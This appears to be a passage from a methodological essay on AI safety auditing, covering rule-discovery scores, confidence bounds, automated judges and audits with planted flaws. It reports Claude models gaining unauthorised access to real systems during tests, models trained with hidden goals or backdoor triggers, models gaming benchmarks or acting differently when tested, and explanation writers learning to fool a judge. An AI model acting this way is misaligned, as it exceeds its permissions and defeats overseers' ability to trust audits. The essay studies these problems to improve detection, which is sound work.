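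The search begins with all five documents and removes them one at a time. If the model fails to give the answer with documents 2, 3 and 5, no rule using only some of these three can be valid, because the prompt with all three would be an exception. RUBEN can therefore skip every smaller set drawn from them. This pruning matters because ten documents have 1,024 possible sets and 20 have about a million.

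RUBEN requires 100% precision over the possible sets of documents and then removes every unnecessary condition. It doesn't require a minimum recall. If document 4 is also enough by itself, RUBEN reports two rules, which together cover 20 of the 32 sets. The model may still say 9 a.m. for some of the other 12, so a rule shows that its documents are sufficient for the answer but not that they are necessary.

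Perfect precision is a severe requirement when answers vary at random. If the model gives the expected answer 99% of the time, a rule that covers eight sets has a 92% chance of passing. With ten documents, a rule that names one of them covers 512 sets, so it has only a 0.6% chance of passing. Rorseth and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in the model or the judge can change the rules between runs. For such systems, a threshold slightly below 100% would make more sense.

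### Scores for groups with many errors

Some slice-discovery tools search a table of evaluation results and define each group, or slice, by a rule. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, which lets users browse slices by their size and by how much their errors differ from those on the remaining data. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) explains that Slice Finder gives priority to slices with fewer conditions and leaves out any slice that falls within a broader one that already meets its requirements. This reduces repetition but can hide a smaller slice with a much higher error rate.

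Sagadeeva and Boehm's SliceLine instead combines error rate and size in one score. With a weight α between 0 and 1, the score is

α × (lift − 1) − (1 − α) × (1/coverage − 1),

where lift is the slice's error rate divided by the overall one. The whole dataset scores 0, and SliceLine reports only slices that score higher. If harmful transcripts count as errors, the auditor's rules get these scores:

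| Weight α | Tiny | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2,475 | −475 | −10 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | −1,970 | −370 | −2.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | −203 | −3.4 | 25.1 | 4.5 |

Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments mostly use a weight of 0.95, their description of the algorithm lists 0.5 as the default, and the documentation of the SliceLine library for Python gives 0.6. The broad rule ranks first at 0.6 and the middle rule at 0.95, so an auditor who kept the default could get a different answer from one who copied the experiments. The middle rule overtakes the broad rule at about 0.64, and the narrow rule ranks first above 0.98.

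A little algebra explains the negative scores. Lift equals recall divided by coverage, so the formula becomes

(α × recall − (1 − α))/coverage − (2α − 1).

When α is at least 0.5, a slice can score above 0 only if its recall, the share of all errors it contains, is greater than (1 − α)/α. The choice of α therefore sets a hidden threshold for recall. At α = 0.95 the threshold is 5.3%, which the narrow rule just misses with a recall of 5%. At α = 0.6 it is 67%, which excludes the middle rule. At α = 0.5 it is 100%, which no slice can exceed. Even a slice containing every error and nothing else scores 0, so SliceLine can't report anything.

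Sagadeeva and Boehm call 0.5 balanced because, they say, a slice with twice the error rate and half the size of another gets the same score. By their formula, its score is twice as large, so the broad rule's −0.33 would become −0.67. *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, by Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm, presents a later version for data that change over time. It has the same problem because it keeps the formula and also lists 0.5 as the default.

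SliceLine also sets a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger. For the auditor, the minimum is 100 transcripts, which excludes the tiny and narrow rules at any weight. This guards against some chance findings but not against the effects of a long search.

A slice can score well and still be a poor explanation. On the MuSiQue questions, Repantis and colleagues found that SliceLine returned a slice with an error rate of 55%, compared with 44% overall. One of its two conditions, that the supporting paragraphs weren't next to each other, did little to narrow the slice because it was true of 141 of the 150 questions.

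### When a language model labels the examples

SliceLine can use only properties already in the table. For images, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) adds columns for features such as how much of a person is hidden. For text, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label examples for any criterion a user can put into words.

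Labelling mistakes then affect the score, especially for a condition that few examples meet. Suppose a language model finds all 200 transcripts that meet the middle rule's condition but also wrongly includes 1% of the other 9,800. This adds 98 transcripts, nearly all harmless, and lowers the rule's measured precision from 60% to about 41%. Recall hardly changes. An auditor should therefore hand-check a sample of the examples that the language model labels as meeting the condition.

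### Differences described in words

A language model can also propose the rules. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a system that describes how two collections of text differ. Their test problems include comparing the outputs of two language models, and comparing the questions a model got right with those it got wrong. The system gives GPT-3 the user's goal and samples from both collections, and collects 60 candidate descriptions. A second model then judges which texts fit each description, and the system keeps the descriptions that pass a strict significance test.

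The main score, validity, is the average certainty that a description is true of a text in A, minus the same average for B. If A holds the harmful transcripts, B holds the harmless ones, and each judgement is yes or no, the first average is recall and the second is the false-positive rate. Validity then ranks descriptions in the same order as WRAcc, so it places the auditor's broad rule above the middle one.

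Unlike precision, F1 and correlation, validity stays roughly the same if the auditor samples equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts. But a description can have high validity even when most of the transcripts it covers are harmless.

Zhong and colleagues score relevance separately because a perfectly valid description can be useless. If the goal is to learn how the writing style of good essays differs from that of weak ones, "achieves higher scores" has a validity of 1 but doesn't describe style. "Contains harmful behaviour" would be just as useless as a description of the auditor's harmful transcripts. On 300 artificial problems where the collections also differed in a way unrelated to the goal, the system was correct 12% more often when it was given the goal.

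Sovrano and colleagues (2026) use a similar first step in work on arithmetic. A language model compares examples that another model gets right with those it gets wrong, then proposes properties such as "first operand divisible by 3". Their program keeps the properties that best separate the two groups and combines them into rules. They score the final rules by correlation, which penalises false positives more heavily than validity does when the target is rare.

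Validity is more natural for comparing two models' answers to the same prompts, since neither set of answers is a rare target. If a new model apologises in 30% of its answers and the old one in 10%, the validity of "apologises" is 0.20, which is easy to interpret. But if the new model also deletes a user's files in 1% of its answers and the old one never does, the validity of "deletes files" is only 0.01, so a list sorted by validity would put the apologies far above the deletions.

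## Which measures suit a safety audit?

An auditor with 10,000 transcripts and four candidate rules may want to know where to start reading, whether a rule names a real trigger, how many known failures the rules account for, or whether some other behaviour is absent. These questions need different measures. The last column of the table separates advice that someone has tested from advice inferred from other results.

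| Question | Measure | Report beside it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where should reading start? | Harm found, weighted by severity, minus the cost of reading | The severe cases that the rule misses | Inferred |
| Is a named trigger real? | Lower confidence bound on precision, compared with the base rate | Results on held-out data and on edited inputs | Parts tested separately; combination inferred |
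| Do the rules account for the known failures? | Share of failures that at least one reliable rule covers | False alarms of the whole set, and the failures left over | Inferred |
| Is a behaviour absent? | Upper confidence bound on its rate | What the sample contained, and how often the method finds planted cases | Bound proved mathematically; planted cases tested on small models |

### Where to look first

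A cost-weighted difference suits the choice of what to read first, but counting all harmful transcripts equally can lead to the wrong choice. Moving from the middle rule to the broad rule adds nearly 21 harmless transcripts for each harmful one, so an auditor willing to read only ten would choose the middle rule. But suppose ten of the 200 harmful transcripts are severe, and the middle rule covers two of them while the broad rule covers nine. The broad rule then adds 53 ordinary harmful transcripts and seven severe ones, along with 1,240 harmless ones. The auditor would read 530 of the harmless transcripts to find the 53 ordinary cases, which leaves 710, or about 101 for each severe case. The auditor should therefore choose the broad rule if a severe case is more than about ten times as bad as an ordinary one.

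An auditor can weight recall in the same way. If a severe case counts as 20 ordinary ones, the middle rule's recall falls from 60% to 41%, while the broad rule's stays at 90%. The auditor should also report the raw count, because ten severe cases is a small sample. The broad rule catches nine of them, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 61% on its recall for severe cases.

A broad rule is more attractive still if an automated check, rather than a person, can review what it picks out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. To look for more incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP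 addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that the scan picked out. The first stage of such a search needs high recall above all, because the second stage can remove false alarms but cannot recover transcripts that the first stage dropped.

### Whether a named trigger is real

A trigger can look precise by chance when the sample is small, and a lower confidence bound on its precision guards against this. It can also look precise because it was picked from many candidates, so testing it on held-out data is a useful check. Even a trigger that passes both checks may only correlate with the real cause, which editing the inputs can help reveal.

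In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to follow a four-rule protocol for deciding whether a request for a radiotherapy plan could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for faults in the networks and had to state each one as a condition on the inputs. Before reading any answers from their main experiment, the researchers decided to accept a claimed fault if at least 100 test requests met the condition and the network went wrong, as claimed, on at least 80% of them. A looser standard required only 30%, but the failure also had to be at least 20 times as common among those requests as elsewhere.

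The auditor's middle rule meets the looser standard: 60% of the transcripts it covers are harmful, compared with 0.8% of the others. Transcripts covered by the broad rule are harmful about 51 times as often as the rest, but the rule's precision of 12% is too low. The tiny and narrow rules cover too few transcripts to qualify.

Nusrat and Nusrat's results also show why one cutoff doesn't suit every fault. One network had a planted flaw that made it fail on only 54% of the affected requests. A correct description of the whole affected group therefore couldn't meet the strict 80% cutoff and passed only the looser one.

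Another claim passed because of the mix of test cases. The researchers had planted a hidden trigger in three networks. Requests involving a missing anatomical structure, which should have gone to a physicist, went to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. In a separate test, Claude, which could query the networks but not see their weights, found one of the triggers but described a range 4.5 times too wide. Among requests spread evenly over all volumes, the network failed on only 26% of those in the claimed range, below the looser cutoff. The claim passed only because the test set included thousands of extra requests from inside the true range. An auditor who adds such cases to study a trigger should report precision on ordinary inputs separately.

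Tests on edited inputs also need enough prompts. Suppose the auditor runs 100 prompts with and without the suspected trigger, and the trigger makes five harmless results harmful but never does the reverse. If the trigger had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With 200 prompts and a split of ten to nothing, the figure falls to 0.2%. A real trigger that rarely changes the result can easily look doubtful in the smaller test.

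### Whether the rules account for the known failures

Joint recall, the share of known failures that at least one rule covers, is the natural measure for a set of rules. The auditor's four rules have a joint recall of at least 90%, because the broad rule alone covers 180 of the 200 harmful transcripts. But 88% of the transcripts the broad rule covers are harmless, so it explains little about what makes the others harmful.

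A stricter calculation counts only rules whose lower bound on precision is above 30% after a search through 1,000 rules. The narrow and middle rules qualify. Together they have a recall of 60% to 65%, depending on how much they overlap, which leaves 70 to 80 harmful transcripts unexplained. A reader needs both figures, because the same audit can accurately be described as "90% covered" and "at least 35% unexplained".

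Adding a rule cannot lower joint recall, so the auditor should also report how many harmless transcripts the full set of rules covers. The auditor should measure both recall and precision on held-out data, since someone who reads 200 failures can write explanations that fit those 200. If the finished rules cover 45 of 50 new failures, their recall is 90%, with a lower bound of about 80%.

The remaining failures are worth reading individually because they may have a separate cause. Four of Nusrat and Nusrat's early networks ignored the protocol's rule about the jawbone, as intended, and Claude described that flaw almost perfectly. But the networks also passed 24% to 28% of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure, a second fault that the researchers hadn't planted and Claude didn't report.

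In another early network, Claude claimed one fault, which applied to 472 test requests. The network was wrong on 42% of them, compared with 0.6% of the others, so the fault was real. But it accounted for only 7% of the network's 2,742 errors, and its high lift did not show how many errors were left unexplained.

### Whether a behaviour is absent

An auditor who finds no example of a behaviour can still put an upper bound on its rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a bound of about 3/*n*. With 3,000 samples the bound is 0.1%, or about 0.16% if one sample shows the behaviour.

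A rate of 0.1% can still mean a lot of harm. A model that handles ten million requests a day could produce the behaviour 10,000 times a day without contradicting the result. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean samples.

The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. If the 3,000 samples are 100 prompts run 30 times each, the auditor knows a good deal about those 100 prompts but much less about others. In the worst case, where each prompt either always or never leads to the behaviour, the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

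Even a large independent sample covers only the population it came from. Suppose all 3,000 are agent tasks, which make up 15% of a model's use. The result then sets an upper limit of 0.015% of all use for harm in agent tasks, but no limit for harm in chats. It also doesn't cover inputs that rarely or never occur in the sample, such as a secret phrase that someone has trained the model to respond to. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently in one. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

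Anthropic's search for incidents shows the problem with an incomplete population. Its first scan found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set. Staff came across that set later, while assembling transcripts to share with outside evaluators, and found a fourth incident in it. A confidence bound calculated from the 141,000 transcripts would not have accounted for the missing set.

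The wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding four out of four gives a lower bound on recall of only 47%, even if the four are typical of what the scan might miss. They may not be, since the people who designed the scan already knew about them. The scan gives good evidence that the company's records don't contain many other obvious cases of this type. It gives much weaker evidence about incidents that leave different traces.

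Some rare behaviours may be predictable before anyone sees them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce an unwanted answer, instead of recording one yes or no per prompt. The highest of these probabilities rises regularly as the number of prompts grows. By extrapolating this trend, they could forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A simple count leaves out these probabilities, and a prompt with a one-in-500 chance of producing a harmful answer will usually look harmless in a single run. The forecast still depends on later prompts resembling the tested ones, which is also the main weakness of the 3/*n* bound.

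### Errors by an automated judge

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows which transcripts are harmful. In most audits of this size, another language model labels the transcripts, and its errors affect every measure. Suppose this model flags 90% of harmful transcripts (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). On average it flags 180 harmful transcripts and 98 harmless ones, so the apparent base rate is 2.78% instead of 2%.

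| | Middle rule, true labels | Middle rule, judge's labels | Broad rule, true labels | Broad rule, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 54% | 12% | 11.7% |
| Recall | 60% | 39% | 90% | 63% |
| Lift | 30 | 19.6 | 6 | 4.2 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Precision changes little, but lift and recall fall by about a third. They fall because more than a third of the flags are mistakes scattered among harmless transcripts, most of which a good rule would not cover.

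If the judge's error rates are known, and are the same everywhere, a formula recovers the true rate in any group:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate)/(sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.0278 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 2%, for the whole collection and 60% for the middle rule, so the lift returns to 30. The auditor has to estimate the false-alarm rate, however, and when harm is rare, a small error in that estimate can change the corrected lift a great deal. If a person checks 500 harmless transcripts and finds that the judge flagged five, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected lift could then range from about 22 to more than 100.

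Reading all 278 flagged transcripts is a better use of the auditor's time. This removes the 98 mistakes and leaves 180 harmful transcripts, of which the middle rule covers 108. Recall is again 60%. Lift is also back to 30, because the judge's misses lower the rate inside the rule and the overall rate by the same proportion. Only precision is still too low, at 54%.

Reading the flags also protects against a worse problem, in which a rule describes the judge instead of the model. Suppose the judge tends to mistake swearing for harm. The condition "contains swearing" covers 500 transcripts, ten of them harmful, so swearing has no connection with harm. But the judge flags nine of the harmful transcripts and 98 (20%) of the harmless ones, which gives swearing an apparent lift of almost 6. A holdout would confirm this lift, because the same judge labels the holdout. Editing out the swearing might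 confirm it too, because the judge would then change its verdict. A person who read the 107 flagged transcripts would find only nine harmful ones.

Misses are harder to check. If the judge overlooks half the harm in languages other than English, "is in English" will look like a trigger, and reading the flagged transcripts won't reveal the mistake. The judge passes 9,722 of the auditor's transcripts, and 20 of those are harmful. A random sample of 300 passed transcripts would contain about 0.6 harmful ones on average. The auditor can learn more by adding transcripts known to be harmful to the judge's queue, in several languages and formats, and counting how many it flags.

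These errors also affect claims of absence. Among 3,000 harmless transcripts, the judge would flag about 30, and someone has to read them before the auditor can report that there were no cases. If the judge's sensitivity is 90%, the upper bound on the true rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.11%. If nobody knows the sensitivity, the auditor can't calculate this bound.

### Audits with planted flaws

Measuring recall requires a count of all the failures, which nobody has while some are still unknown. Researchers can instead plant flaws in a model and ask an auditor who doesn't know about them to look for problems. The share of planted flaws that the auditor finds is a recall, though only for flaws like those. Models without planted flaws are just as important in this test, because an auditor who reports a problem every time would also get perfect recall.

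Three studies from November 2026 did this with clinical models. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of their radiotherapy networks, with no tools and no data. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) used GPT-6 Astra as the auditor and let it run calculations on networks that predicted deaths from brain haemorrhage among simulated patients. They had trained one network on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, so that it underestimated this group's risk.

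In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on real data from a stroke trial. They also made 24 flawed copies, each of which underestimated the risk of one group, reversed the effect of a known risk factor or had a sudden step in risk. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times and could see only their predictions.

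| Study | Planted flaws found | Models without a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nusrat and Nusrat, radiotherapy | 16 of 18 networks | Of 5 networks: 2 cleared, 1 cleared tentatively when forced to answer, 1 false alarm, 1 without a verdict |
| Liu and Yang, simulated patients | 6 of 6 runs on one network | 1 false alarm in 6 runs on one network |
| Liu and Yang, stroke trial | 69 of 72 runs on 24 models | At least one problem reported in 21 of 24 runs on 8 models |

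The detection rates are high, but the runs aren't all independent. In the stroke study, the three runs on a flawed model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 24 results. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. The one flaw Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed effects.

The right-hand column is less encouraging for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe. Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems per run on the unmodified stroke models, compared with 10.0 on the flawed ones. Across all the runs, a program could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed. The check was fairly strict, because it required a fault to change the odds of a bad outcome by about 28% on average. Most of the failed reports described something that was present but too small to pass, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find.

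The order of the reports helped only when the model had a serious flaw. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. In the 21 runs that reported problems in unmodified models, the first problem listed passed the check in six runs and could not be found in 11. Liu and Yang conclude that a program should check each reported problem on the model before a person reads it, and their experiment directly supports this.

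Detection rates also differed by type of flaw. Nusrat and Nusrat's 16 successes included all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, but only one of the three with a hidden trigger. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a network has a trigger, then runs an audit that finds a third of triggers and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7%. With a detection rate of 96%, it would fall to 0.4%. The overall figure of 16 out of 18 would therefore mislead someone worried mainly about triggers. Nusrat and Nusrat also cite work showing that people can build triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal.

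Simple programs did as well as the language models in much of this work. A script written for the stroke study found all 24 flaws. For the radiotherapy networks, comparing each decision with the written protocol revealed every flaw, and running all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds. Direct testing is the better choice where an auditor can write down the correct behaviour exactly. The scripts had an advantage because the people who wrote them knew which kinds of flaw to look for, but the stroke study's prompt also listed the three kinds of problem for Astra to report. These results don't show how well either approach would find an unfamiliar kind of flaw.

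The models were also tiny, with at most 38,401 weights, and none produced language. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, came closer to a safety audit. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This is encouraging evidence that such an audit can work. But because all four teams studied the same model, their results reflect differences between the teams and their access, and cannot be used to estimate how many kinds of hidden goal an audit would catch.

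An auditor can apply the same idea on a small scale by planting several versions of a behaviour, from obvious to subtle, and reporting the detection rate for each before claiming that the behaviour is absent. For language models, this advice is partly extrapolated from the clinical studies.

### Explanations written for the score

A high score is weaker evidence that an explanation is good if its writer knew the scoring method. The writer is increasingly a language model, which can try many versions. A measure such as F1 penalizes explanations that are much too narrow or too broad, but a writer with access to the judge can still learn which phrases lead to a yes from the judge.

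A model may take a numerical goal too literally, as an experiment on repairing a network shows. Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to raise the predicted risk of women farmers over 65 by exactly 1.6 units and leave all other patients unchanged. The network couldn't do this perfectly, because its predictions change smoothly with age. Without a stated tolerance, Astra chose to minimize the largest error for any patient, and in all three runs it added 0.8 to everyone's predicted risk. The farmers' predictions were then 0.8 too low and all the others 0.8 too high. No other answer would have had a smaller maximum error, but this one was useless as a repair.

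An explanation can also score better by being longer. In the stroke study, Astra's simplified formulas explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, while an analyst's formulas explained 95.9%. But Astra's formulas typically had 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. The instructions allowed as many terms as needed, and the score included no penalty for length.

A score is least informative when the same formula is used both to produce a report and to check it. In the stroke study, none of the script's 45 reports failed the check. Liu and Yang point out that this was almost certain, because the script chose what to report using the same measures as the check, with thresholds at least as strict. The result does not show how precise the script would be by another standard.

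These examples suggest that an auditor should select explanations with one measure and accept them with another, using data that the explanations' writer has never seen. Someone else should write the test inputs, since the writer could choose ones that resemble the known failures. These precautions are inferences, as none of the three clinical studies compared audits with and without them.

The model under audit can also learn to do well on a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to game those benchmarks. A low failure rate on a test that influenced training may be a poor guide to the failure rate elsewhere.

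### Judging a claim of low risk

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its own models. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company's report breaks its argument into separate claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Other claims concern whether the models could have strong hidden capabilities and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

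An auditor assessing known misalignment needs the rate and severity of each behaviour and the share of incidents that the known causes explain. Evidence that there is no unknown misalignment has to include how likely the company's methods were to find such a problem if it existed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

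Risk depends on both the chance of a failure and the damage it could do, so evidence that a model can't do much damage supports a rating of "low" even if nobody can rule out bad intentions. That rating holds only while the model's capabilities remain limited. A "low" rating is also weak evidence of low risk if the method would probably give the same rating at a higher level of risk, as with the audit that found only a third of triggers.

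METR also separated a conclusion from its support when it reviewed the company's case on the risk that AI could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

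Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none. The internal report included examples that readers of the public version could not see, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
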